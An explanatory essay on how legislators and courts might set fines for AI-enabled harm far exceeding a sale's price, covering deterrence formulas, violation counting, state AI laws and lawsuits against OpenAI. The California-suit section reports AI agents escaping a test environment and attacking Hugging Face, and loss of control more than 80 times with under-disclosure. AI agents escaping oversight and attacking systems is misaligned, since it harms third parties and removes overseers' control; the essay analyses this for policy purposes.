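# Setting penalties for AI-enabled harm that far exceeds the value of the sale

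## What a penalty has to achieve when the harm is far larger than the sale

Companies that develop large AI models mostly sell model access, meaning that customers use the model over a network, by subscription or through a programming interface, and never receive a copy. A few hundred dollars buys a good deal of access. A customer who uses it to commit fraud, break into computer systems or build a weapon can cause losses of millions or billions of dollars. If the law requires the company to check its customers or block certain uses, and the company fails to do so, a legislator, regulator or court has to decide how much the company should pay.

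The penalty base is the quantity officials start from when they calculate a fine. It may be the price of the sale, the company's revenue, the cost of training the model, the harm, or a fixed sum per violation. When a shop overcharges a customer by $50, the gain and the harm are equal, so it hardly matters which one the law uses. When a company sells access to an AI model, the harm can be thousands of times the price, and a fine based on the wrong quantity may be too small for the company to notice. Officials need to know what they want the fine to achieve before they choose a base.

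They also need to know what else the company will have to pay. A civil penalty is money a company owes the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. A criminal fine also goes to the state, but only after a conviction, which prosecutors have to prove to a higher standard. Compensation goes to the victims and matches what they lost. Punitive damages also go to the victims, on top of compensation, to punish the company and deter others. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) treats fines and damages interchangeably, because who receives the money mostly makes no difference to deterrence. A company weighs the total it expects to pay, so if courts will already make it compensate the victims, a civil penalty only has to supply the rest of the amount needed to deter it. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies the same reasoning to juries. It argues that punitive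 damages are ordinarily justified only if the company had a significant chance of escaping liability, since otherwise compensation already makes it bear the harm.

### Three targets for a fine

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in their survey *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the economic theory of deterrence to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century, and note that economists then largely neglected it until the late 1960s. The Chicago economist Gary Becker revived it in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968 that treats offenders as people who compare costs and benefits like anybody else. On this view, a company breaks a rule when its gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the probability that officials discover, prove and punish the violation.

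Three targets follow, and each has its own formula. Let *p* be the chance that any one rule-breaking sale ends in a fine.

The least demanding target is to make a known precaution worth taking. If the precaution costs *c* per sale and a company that takes it never pays the fine, then the company will take it as soon as

fine > *c* ÷ *p*

In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell imagine a harm of $1,000, a $700 precaution that would prevent it, and a 25% chance of detection. Any fine above $2,800 is enough to induce the precaution, because a quarter of it is more than $700.

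A second possible target is the profit. If the company gains *g* from each rule-breaking sale, the fine that leaves it with nothing on average is

fine = *g* ÷ *p*

The division matters because disgorgement, an order to give up the profit, takes back only *g*, and the company pays it only when caught. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) describe an act that earns $100 and has an even chance of causing $500 of harm. An order to hand over the $100 whenever the harm occurs costs the offender $50 on average, so the act is still profitable.

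The most demanding target is to make the company bear the whole harm. Let *h* be the harm in a case of misuse and *q* the chance that such a case, once it has happened, ends in a fine. Then

fine = *h* ÷ *q*

If the harm is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 25%, the fine is $4,000. Becker adds the cost of catching and convicting the offender, because the offence imposes that cost on the public too. In the survey's version of this calculation, if the state spends $500 to impose the fine, the fine should rise from $4,000 to $4,500.

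The two chances, *p* and *q*, are easy to confuse. The company profits from every sale but causes harm in only a few, so a fine based on profit should use the chance per sale, and a fine based on harm should use the chance per harmful case. Using the wrong one makes the fine wrong by the ratio between the two.

### One $2,000 sale

Suppose a company sells model access for $2,000 and makes $1,000 profit on each sale. One sale in 100 leads to severe misuse that causes $10 million of harm. The state penalises one such case in five. Screening customers would prevent the misuse and cost $300 a sale.

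The company therefore pays a fine once in 500 unscreened sales. Over those 500 sales, it takes in $1 million, keeps $500,000 of that as profit, and saves $150,000 by not screening. Five customers cause $50 million of harm between them, and one of the five cases ends in a penalty. That one fine has to account for all 500 sales, so it must be $150,000 to cancel the savings, $500,000 to remove the profit, or $50 million to match the harm.

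Now take a fine that sounds severe, twice the price of the sale.

| Fine | Average cost per unscreened sale | Profit left on an unscreened sale | Profit on a screened sale | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 (twice the price) | $8 | $992 | $700 | Sells without screening |
| $150,000 (cost of the precaution) | $300 | $700 | $700 | Is indifferent; a dollar more and it screens |
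| $500,000 (the profit) | $1,000 | $0 | $700 | Screens |
| $50 million (the harm) | $100,000 | a loss of $99,000 | $700 | Screens |

The $4,000 fine costs the company $8 a sale and changes nothing. A fine set as a multiple of the price would have no effect unless it were more than 75 times the price. A regulator who confused the two chances would do little better, because dividing the $1,000 profit by one in five gives a fine of $5,000, which costs the company $10 a sale.

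The company screens at every fine between $150,000 and $50 million. The size of the fine stops mattering above a threshold because, in this example, the precaution works completely and a company that takes it never pays. Craswell argues that if those who comply can be sure of paying nothing, the penalty could in theory rise to infinity without deterring anyone too much. The $50 million fine is correct in this case, but it is 333 times larger than it needs to be.

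The fine also depends on how often the state penalises harmful cases. If it penalised one in two instead of one in five, the company would pay once in 200 sales, and the three fines would fall to $60,000, $200,000 and $20 million. Enforcement uses up money while a fine only transfers it, so economists after Becker reached the awkward result that, in the simplest model, the cheapest policy is a very high fine and very little enforcement. In that model, a fine of $10,000 with a 10% chance deters exactly as well as a fine of $4,000 with a 25% chance, and needs fewer inspectors. The argument fails once the fine exceeds what the company can pay, and with harms in the tens of millions that may happen early.

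### Where the arithmetic misleads

Real screening will not stop every misuse. Suppose it stops half, and suppose the company is strictly liable, meaning that it pays whenever one of its penalised customers causes harm, whether or not it screened. A screened sale now ends in a fine once in 1,000 times instead of never. The $150,000 fine fails, since screening costs $300 and saves only $150 in expected fines. What counts is the difference that the precaution makes, and the first formula becomes

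fine > *c* ÷ (*p* without the precaution − *p* with it)

which gives $300,000.

Craswell argues that the textbook rule, which sets the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of being penalised, is almost never necessary. In his example, a firm has a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage, and it can alter its plant so that a leak would do only $5 million. The alteration is worth $10,000 to society. If the firm faces a 25% chance of liability either way, the alteration saves it only $2,500 in expected damages, and multiplying damages by four raises the saving to $10,000. But careful firms are often less likely to be punished, because prosecutors leave them alone or courts believe them. If the alteration also cuts the chance of liability from 25% to 10%, the firm saves the full $10,000 without a multiplier. Multiplying damages by four would then save it $40,000, and it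 would spend too much on care.

The same thing happens with the half-effective screening. If regulators go easier on companies that screen, so that only one screened sale in 5,000 ends in a fine, the fine that makes screening worthwhile drops from $300,000 to about $167,000. Lenient treatment of careful sellers can replace a large part of the fine. Craswell notes that the traditional rule still gives the right incentives if officials recalculate the multiplier for each defendant, but that few if any legal systems do this.

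A company also acts through employees, whose incentives may differ from its own. *Public Enforcement of Law* is fairly optimistic that a firm that expects to pay for the harm will monitor its staff and write their contracts to prevent it. The exception is an employee whose assets are small relative to the damage he or she can do. The firm can do no worse than dismiss such a person, so the survey suggests that a personal threat of prison may be useful. *Punitive Damages* is more pessimistic about punishment, as distinct from deterrence, because the cost of an award against a corporation often falls on shareholders and customers while the culpable employees go unpunished.

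The evidence casts doubt on whether large awards deter in practice. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998), W. Kip Viscusi compared US states with and without punitive damages on measures including accident rates, chemical spills and medical malpractice injuries, and found no significant deterrent effect. This weakens the case for relying on the size of a penalty alone, but it counts less against a fine that a regulator announces in advance for a specific failure. Viscusi describes punitive damages as striking more or less at random, and a company cannot plan for a penalty it cannot foresee. Deterrence depends on what the company believes about its chance of being penalised, as Craswell also notes, so a fine calculated from the true chance will deter too little if the company thinks the chance is lower.

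### Choosing a target by what officials know

Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the best-known account of when to use which kind of penalty in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984; summarised in *Regulation* as *The Carrot and the Stick*, 1985). He defines a price as money the law charges for something it permits, and a sanction as a penalty for something it forbids. Prices suit conduct that is sometimes worth the harm it causes. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, uses pollution and speeding as examples: a factory's output may be worth more than the damage from its smoke, and a driver's hurry may justify the extra risk. For such conduct the fine should equal the harm, and the company can then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

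Under Cooter's rule, officials should use a sanction when they know the right behaviour but cannot measure the harm in each case, and a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is right. With a sanction, a company's cost jumps at the line between allowed and forbidden conduct, so companies respond much more to where officials draw the line than to moderate changes in the size of the fine. The flat stretch in the table above is an example of this.

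By that test, selling without screening calls for a sanction, because it saves $300 and creates an expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) of $100,000. The penalty does not need to leave room for the rare case in which that is a good bargain. Becker reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If an offence always does more harm than good, and enforcement costs nothing, the right punishment is one high enough to stop it. That punishment does not depend on whether the misuse would have cost $10 million or $100 million.

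A penalty should aim to remove the profit when the sale should not have happened. If the law bars the buyer from having access, no amount of screening makes the sale lawful, so the company's gain from breaking the rule is the whole $1,000, not the $300 it saved. *Punitive Damages* gives a related reason, that the law may want to deprive people of gains from malicious acts because society attaches no value to those gains.

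The penalty should be based on the harm when a serious risk remains after every sensible precaution. In the earlier example, where screening stops only half of the misuse, each screened sale still carries $50,000 of expected harm against $700 of profit. Under a fault rule, the company pays only if it failed to screen, so it keeps selling at $2,000 and the public bears the risk. Polinsky and Shavell call this the problem of activity levels. A standard of care makes companies careful, but it does not make them do less of something that is dangerous even when done carefully. If the company had to pay for the harm, it would need to charge about $51,300 a sale to cover its costs, the screening and the expected fines, and only buyers who valued access that highly would buy it. Fines that rise with the harm also give a company already in breach a reason not to make things worse. A polluter who owes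 $100 for each gallon, for example, has a reason to stop at one gallon that a flat fine would not provide.

The smaller targets also leave little room for mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell, in their paper on harm and gain, show that if officials estimate a $1,000 gain at $950 and set the fine to match, the act stays profitable by $50 whether it does $2,000 of harm or $200,000. A $50 error in estimating the harm would hardly matter, because a fine based on the harm would still far exceed the gain. They also simulated a million people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. With errors of no more than $1, fines based on the gain lost 32% of the social benefit that error-free fines would have produced, while fines based on the harm lost less than 1%. Even with errors of up to $25 in the harm and only $1 in the gain, fines based on the harm lost 4% and fines based on the gain lost 35%.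 The simulation assumes gains and harms of similar size, and each wrong decision does more damage when the harm is far larger than the gain.

Their remedy is to take the gain and add enough to cover a likely underestimate, which works well in the $2,000 example. A fine of exactly $150,000 fails if screening costs $301. A fine of $500,000 makes screening worthwhile even if the company faces a penalty only once in 1,600 sales instead of once in 500, and it keeps an unscreened sale from being profitable whatever screening costs. A regulator who knows that the precaution works, and roughly what it costs, can therefore set a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars without estimating the harm. A regulator who knows the company's margins but not the precaution can set a fine above $500,000. A regulator who knows neither has to base the fine on the harm, at $50 million, and leave the company to find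 out what prevents it.

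## Deciding what is punished and how violations are counted

The formulas above depend on how often a violation ends in a fine, so the law has to define a violation. In the $2,000 example, the state fined the seller only after a customer had caused harm. It could instead fine the seller for selling to a forbidden buyer or for skipping the screening, whether or not harm follows. This choice determines what officials must prove and how many cases they can bring. Where the law sets a fixed sum per violation, the choice also determines how large the total fine can grow.

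### Harm, sale or broken duty

A regulator who punishes the harm has to prove that it happened, that the customer caused it, and that the model contributed. The model's contribution is usually the hardest to prove, because the company can answer that the customer would have found the same information elsewhere. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made an argument of this sort in three private suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company told a federal court that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. California and New York have written something close to this defence into their AI laws. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, neither law counts a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that the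 public can get in much the same form elsewhere.

A regulator who punishes the sale only has to show that the law barred it, not that anyone suffered a loss. Export control works this way, with a maximum fine of a set sum per violation or a multiple of the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Most of the evidence is in the company's own records. But the law needs a list or a definition of forbidden buyers, and many people who would misuse a model are not on any list.

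The remaining option is to punish the breach of a duty to screen customers, monitor use, report incidents or tell the truth about safety. The regulator compares what the company did with what the rule required, and does not have to identify a victim or prove causation. Officials can also find breaches by inspection, so a smaller fine can deter them. In the $2,000 example, one unscreened sale in 500 ended in a fine, and the fine had to exceed $150,000 to make the $300 screening worthwhile. If inspectors instead audited the sales records and penalised one unscreened sale in 20, any fine above $6,000 per penalised sale would be enough.

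A duty also covers near misses, which are violations that create a serious risk but cause little or no harm. In the example, 495 of the 500 unscreened customers did no damage, but the company was just as careless with them as with the other five.

A company can fulfill a duty perfectly and still sell something dangerous. A duty to tell the truth is especially easy to satisfy, because a company can avoid making false claims about safety by making none. Such a duty has force only if another rule requires the company to publish something.

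### Strict liability and fault

A fault rule requires the regulator to establish what a careful company would have done, which is difficult when the defendant knows far more about its own model than the court does. Strict liability for harm removes that requirement and also covers the risk that remains after screening, but the regulator still has to prove causation.

A specific duty is something of a compromise, because the legislature settles the standard in advance and the regulator only has to show that the company missed it. The wording still matters a great deal. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and have to file fewer reports. New York allows 72 hours, and Gluck notes that the period also starts when the developer learns facts that would support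 a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That covers a company that had the facts and avoided the conclusion, but not one that never collected the facts.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, combines fault-based and strict liability claims. To win a civil penalty under the state's consumer law, the Florida Attorney General must show an unfair or deceptive practice and wilfulness, but "wilful" means only that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. For negligence, the state must prove a duty, a breach and injuries caused by the breach. For gross negligence, it must also prove conscious disregard for safety. Under strict liability, the state does not have to prove a lack of care, but it must prove that ChatGPT is a product,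 that it had a defect or lacked adequate warnings, and that this caused the injuries. OpenAI denies in the shooting cases that ChatGPT is a product. Florida may therefore find it easier to win a penalty for a misleading statement about safety than damages for a death.

### One failure counted four ways

Suppose a statute reads: "No company may give model access to a customer it has not screened, or claim to screen customers when it does not. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each violation." The company from the earlier example breaks this rule for 90 days. In that time it sells access to 500 unscreened customers at $2,000 each, and each sends the model 4,000 queries. One sentence on its website claims that it screens every customer. A court could count the violations in at least four ways.

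| Unit | Violations | Maximum penalty | How the company avoids the next violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 1 | $10,000 | Deletes the sentence |
| Day | 90 | $900,000 | Starts screening, or stops selling |
| Customer | 500 | $5 million | Screens the next customer |
| Query | 2 million | $20 billion | Cuts off unscreened customers, starting with the heaviest users |

The maximum penalty is less than a tenth of the $150,000 the company saved by not screening if violations are counted by statement, but 400 times the $50 million of harm if they are counted by query.

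The daily count ignores the size of the business, although its result looks reasonable here. If the company had sold to 50,000 customers in the same 90 days, it would have saved $15 million by not screening them and still have faced a maximum of $900,000. The count by customer grows with the business, and a $10,000 fine makes screening worthwhile if more than 3% of unscreened sales lead to a fine. The count by query allows a penalty of up to $20 billion, so a judge has to find the right figure by some other method, and the company cannot predict it.

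For a duty to screen, it seems best to count violations by customer, because each unscreened customer is a separate decision and risk. For a late report or a missing registration, counting by day makes more sense, since each day of delay adds to the problem and the company can end the delay at any time. False statements are harder to count. A false sentence on a website could be one violation, 90 if the company published it for 90 days, or 500 if 500 customers may have relied on it, so choosing which duty to enforce does not settle how to count violations. A legislature can settle this by stating in the statute that each customer, or each day, is a separate violation.

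### The caps in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) are the main US state laws on the most powerful AI models. Most of their duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws require these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Neither law forbids a sale or requires a company to screen its customers.

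Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers shortly before the final votes, lists the cut among several changes made to answer opponents. The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The legislature therefore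 reduced the number of possible violations as well as the maximum penalty for each. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied its penalty to the cost of training the model.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in this group, and 0.1% of the $1 billion loss that the law treats as catastrophic. Whether it can deter depends on how many violations a court counts. A missing document or an unreported incident is naturally one violation, but a breach of the framework is harder to count. If a developer promised in its framework to screen every customer and skipped 500 of them, the maximum fine would be $1 million if a court counted one violation and $500 million if it counted one for each customer.

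The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. The committee notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A published promise to screen every customer is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures."

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, along with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any subsequent one. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million. The way violations are counted affects both the number of penalties and the maximum for each. If one investigation uncovers five breaches, a court could treat them as five first violations, for a maximum of $5 million, or as one first violation and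 four subsequent ones, for $13 million.

New York does specify how to count violations of one lesser duty. A large developer that operates a frontier model without filing a current statement of its ownership and contacts, or that files false information, owes $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily pay.

New York cannot yet enforce the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 had been in force for most of a year when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the first page of the complaint listed older, more general statutes.

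### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Both state lawsuits against OpenAI rely on laws written for ordinary business misconduct. Florida filed first, on 1 June 2026, against five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while knowing the chatbot could encourage self-harm and violence, and that the company collected children's data without their parents' consent. The Florida Attorney General seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, as well as damages, disgorgement and an injunction.

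Florida does not define what counts as one violation in its counts or its request for relief, and the total penalty would vary enormously with the unit chosen. The count on deception lists five kinds of misrepresentation or omission, which at $10,000 each would come to $50,000 for one defendant. The state also alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, tens of thousands of them under 13, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. One violation per child would mean at least $200 million, and one per user at least $20 billion. Florida puts OpenAI's revenue from users in the state at millions of dollars a year, so counting by user could produce a maximum penalty thousands of times that annual revenue. Disgorgement does not depend on the number of violations, but the state would have to show which part of the profit came from the unlawful conduct.

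Much of the litigation so far has been about which court should hear the case. By July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon in federal court, and Florida was asking to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

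On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The motion appears to be still pending as of early December 2026.

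### California's suit over testing

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over an attack by AI agents running on the company's experimental models. In July, the agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as the foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. No customer requested or paid for the attack, so a fine set as a multiple of the sale price would be zero.

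A fine based on the harm might also be small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, and that its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected. The episode was close to a near miss, and the state's real objection is to the risk. SB 53's reporting duty also fits the episode poorly. According to the committee's summary, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify if that materially raises the catastrophic risk.

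California relies instead on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets the state ask a court to end a danger to the community. The state seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits, and orders to stop the unlawful practices and abate the nuisance.

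In a separate complaint, against Hyundai, the California Attorney General describes the penalties under this law as mandatory "for each act of unfair competition", but what counts as an act in the OpenAI case is still open. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state alleges that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If each of 80 incidents were one act, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as one act would bring the total to $3.5 million. If the act were a false assurance about safety, and a court counted it once for each person misled, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion.

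The orders to change OpenAI's practices probably matter more than the penalty unless the court accepts a count of the last kind. Stopping or redesigning the tests could cost the company far more than $400,000, and a court can order that without estimating the harm in dollars. Making OpenAI surrender profits is harder, because an experiment on an unreleased model earns nothing directly and the state would have to trace the gain to later products.

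OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In early December 2026, the case was less than three weeks old, and the court had not yet decided whether unsafe testing is an unfair business practice or, if so, how many times OpenAI had committed it.

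## Estimating the harm and the chance of being penalised

The $2,000 example used assumed values for the two numbers behind a harm-based fine: $10 million of harm and a one-in-five chance that a harmful case ends in a penalty. In a real case, officials have to estimate both numbers and decide how much of the loss to count against the company when someone else committed the crime.

### Listing the losses

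Losses from a cyberattack or fraud usually include money taken, ransoms paid, the cost of investigating and repairing computer systems, income lost while those systems were down, and whatever customers spend to protect themselves afterwards. Deaths and injuries need separate treatment. Officials should count each loss once. If a bank refunds a customer's stolen $500, the total loss is $500, which falls on the bank. Officials should also leave out money that criminals demanded but did not receive.

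The Japan Times (2025) reported that a hacker had used a coding tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, so ransoms from 17 victims could have totalled at most $8.5 million. That figure excludes the damage from exposed health and financial records, which is harder to estimate. Anthropic's subscriptions for individuals cost at most $200 a month at the time, although the hacker may have paid by usage.

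In the autumn of 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies for about $5,000 of AI use, or $50 per break-in. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the estimate to Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. The loss is much less clear, because Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no sign of access to sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site carried only product support information. If cleaning up cost each company $20,000, the total would be $2 million, which is 400 times what the hacker spent but small for a campaign that reached so many companies.

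Another theft, documented in September 2026, had a clearer result. The thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records from 25 companies, according to Claims Journal, or 27, according to *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use Chinese AI models to steal over half million credit cards* reports that the operation cost between $12,000 and $18,000. The harm still depends on how much each stolen record costs the bank and the cardholder. It is at least $6 million at $10 a record, and at least $60 million at $100.

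The attacker sometimes pays nothing. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes criminals who hijack a company's AI account and resell the access, leaving the company with a bill that can exceed $100,000 for a day and reach $1 million. The model's seller may then receive a large payment for the misuse, even though the customer it screened was honest.

All of these are small next to the worst cyberattacks. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through companies around the world, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. AI had no part in it, but it indicates how large a loss one attack can cause. If one sale in a million led to an attack of that size, the expected harm from that possibility alone would be $10,000 a sale, five times the price in the example. An estimate based on a few hundred ordinary thefts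 would leave this out.

### Putting a value on deaths

To add deaths to the other losses, officials need a money value for them. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million. The department updates the figure for prices and incomes, and it was $9.1 million for 2012.

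The California and New York AI laws count 50 deaths as a catastrophe. At $14.2 million per death, that is $710 million in harm. The laws' other threshold, $1 billion in damage, is equivalent to about 70 deaths at that value.

A court would not award this sum to a family. US courts usually base damages on the dead person's lost earnings and the family's own loss, and the awards vary widely. The statistical figure suits a fine better, because a careless seller imposes a small risk on many people before anybody knows who will die.

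The value assigned to a life matters most when deaths make up most of the loss. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly half in lost output and the rest in deaths and ill health. They valued a life at $7 million, which put the early deaths at $4.4 trillion. At the department's current figure, the same deaths would come to about $8.9 trillion. No plausible fine could match either figure, but a regulator could still calculate that a sale with a one-in-a-billion risk of causing a $16 trillion pandemic has an expected harm of $16,000.

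### How much of the loss to attribute to the seller

The customer who carries out the attack is the main wrongdoer, so a court first has to decide whether the seller is liable. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that US courts now tend to treat a third party's misuse as an "intervening cause" that frees the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. They think AI developers will find that hard to argue, since experts and the companies themselves have warned of serious misuse. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable. Judges also sometimes limit liability because its size would be "enormous" or "indeterminate", and they are most likely to do so in the cases where a large payment would matter most.

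Under this test, a company that studies how criminals could use its model creates evidence that it foresaw the crime. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and that the courts cannot fix this by adjusting the rules. The paper concludes that the law also needs regulation that applies before harm occurs.

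If the seller is liable, how much it pays depends on how the law divides the loss among wrongdoers. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them, who can then try to recover a share from the others. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Some states mix the two. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses but pay only their own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. In a 1991 California appeal, *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter*, a jury had assigned 75% of the fault for an assault outside a bar to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim, and the court let the bar use that split to limit what it paid for the victim's non-economic loss.

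A seller assigned 20% of the blame for a $10 million loss would owe $2 million under several liability, but could owe all $10 million under joint liability. The difference is large because attackers often aren't caught and can rarely pay. These rules govern compensation for victims and do not bind a regulator setting a civil penalty. Dividing the loss by blame is also a poor way to set a penalty. If screening would have prevented the whole $10 million loss, a seller who expects to pay $2 million will spend too little on it, however much the attacker was to blame.

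For deterrence the better question is how much harm the sale added, compared with what the attacker could have done without it. Suppose the model makes an attack *r* times as likely to succeed, and never spoils one that would otherwise have worked. Then the share of successful attacks that happened because of the model is

share = 1 − 1 ÷ *r*

A model that doubles the chance of success accounts for half of the successes, or $5 million of a $10 million loss on average.

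#### What the laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the one good attempt to measure *r* for biology under realistic conditions. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, trying to learn without a teacher a set of tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

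Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The group with models did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of significance. The researchers pooled the results across all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the formula, 1.4 gives a share of about 30%, while the bottom of the range gives zero and the top gives 62%.

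This trial is too weak to support a seller's argument that its model contributed nothing. Only nine people finished the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but at the rates they saw, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using the models, so the result is weak evidence about skilled attackers. The study also left out obtaining materials and joining the steps together, so it cannot show how models affect a whole project.

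Hong and colleagues also warn against using their trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, in computer-based tests, beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with the internet alone. If that ratio carried over to the laboratory, the share would be 76%, but the trial by Hong and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that it does. A regulator dealing with a 2026 model would need to run a new trial or accept a wide range of estimates.

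#### When the attacker could have gone elsewhere

In computer crime, the usual alternative to one AI model is another. The September card thieves used open-source AI tools, which suggests that one company's refusal to serve them would not have stopped them. The hacker who spent $5,000 appears to have used both Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each company could argue that the hacker would have managed with the other's product, and if officials accepted both arguments, neither company would owe anything.

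In tort law, when two fires merge and either would have burned the house down, courts hold each fire-setter responsible. A regulator could adapt this by comparing the attack only with what the attacker could have done if every seller had followed the rule. A seller could then not excuse an unscreened sale by arguing that a rival would have made one too. The comparison would still include models that anyone can lawfully download, so the share of the harm attributed to a seller should fall as those models improve.

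In the $2,000 example, attributing 30% of the harm to the company cuts the fine that matches the harm from $50 million to $15 million. The fine that makes screening worthwhile stays at $150,000 because it does not depend on the size of the harm. Attribution matters more for the risk that remains after screening. With the half-effective screening described earlier, the company would have to charge about $51,300 a sale if it bore all of the harm, and about $16,300 if it bore 30%.

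### The chance of being penalised

There seems to be no published estimate of how often a company pays a penalty after a customer misuses its model. Economists have studied this problem longest in cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. How often cartels are penalised is hard to estimate because nobody can count the ones that were never found.

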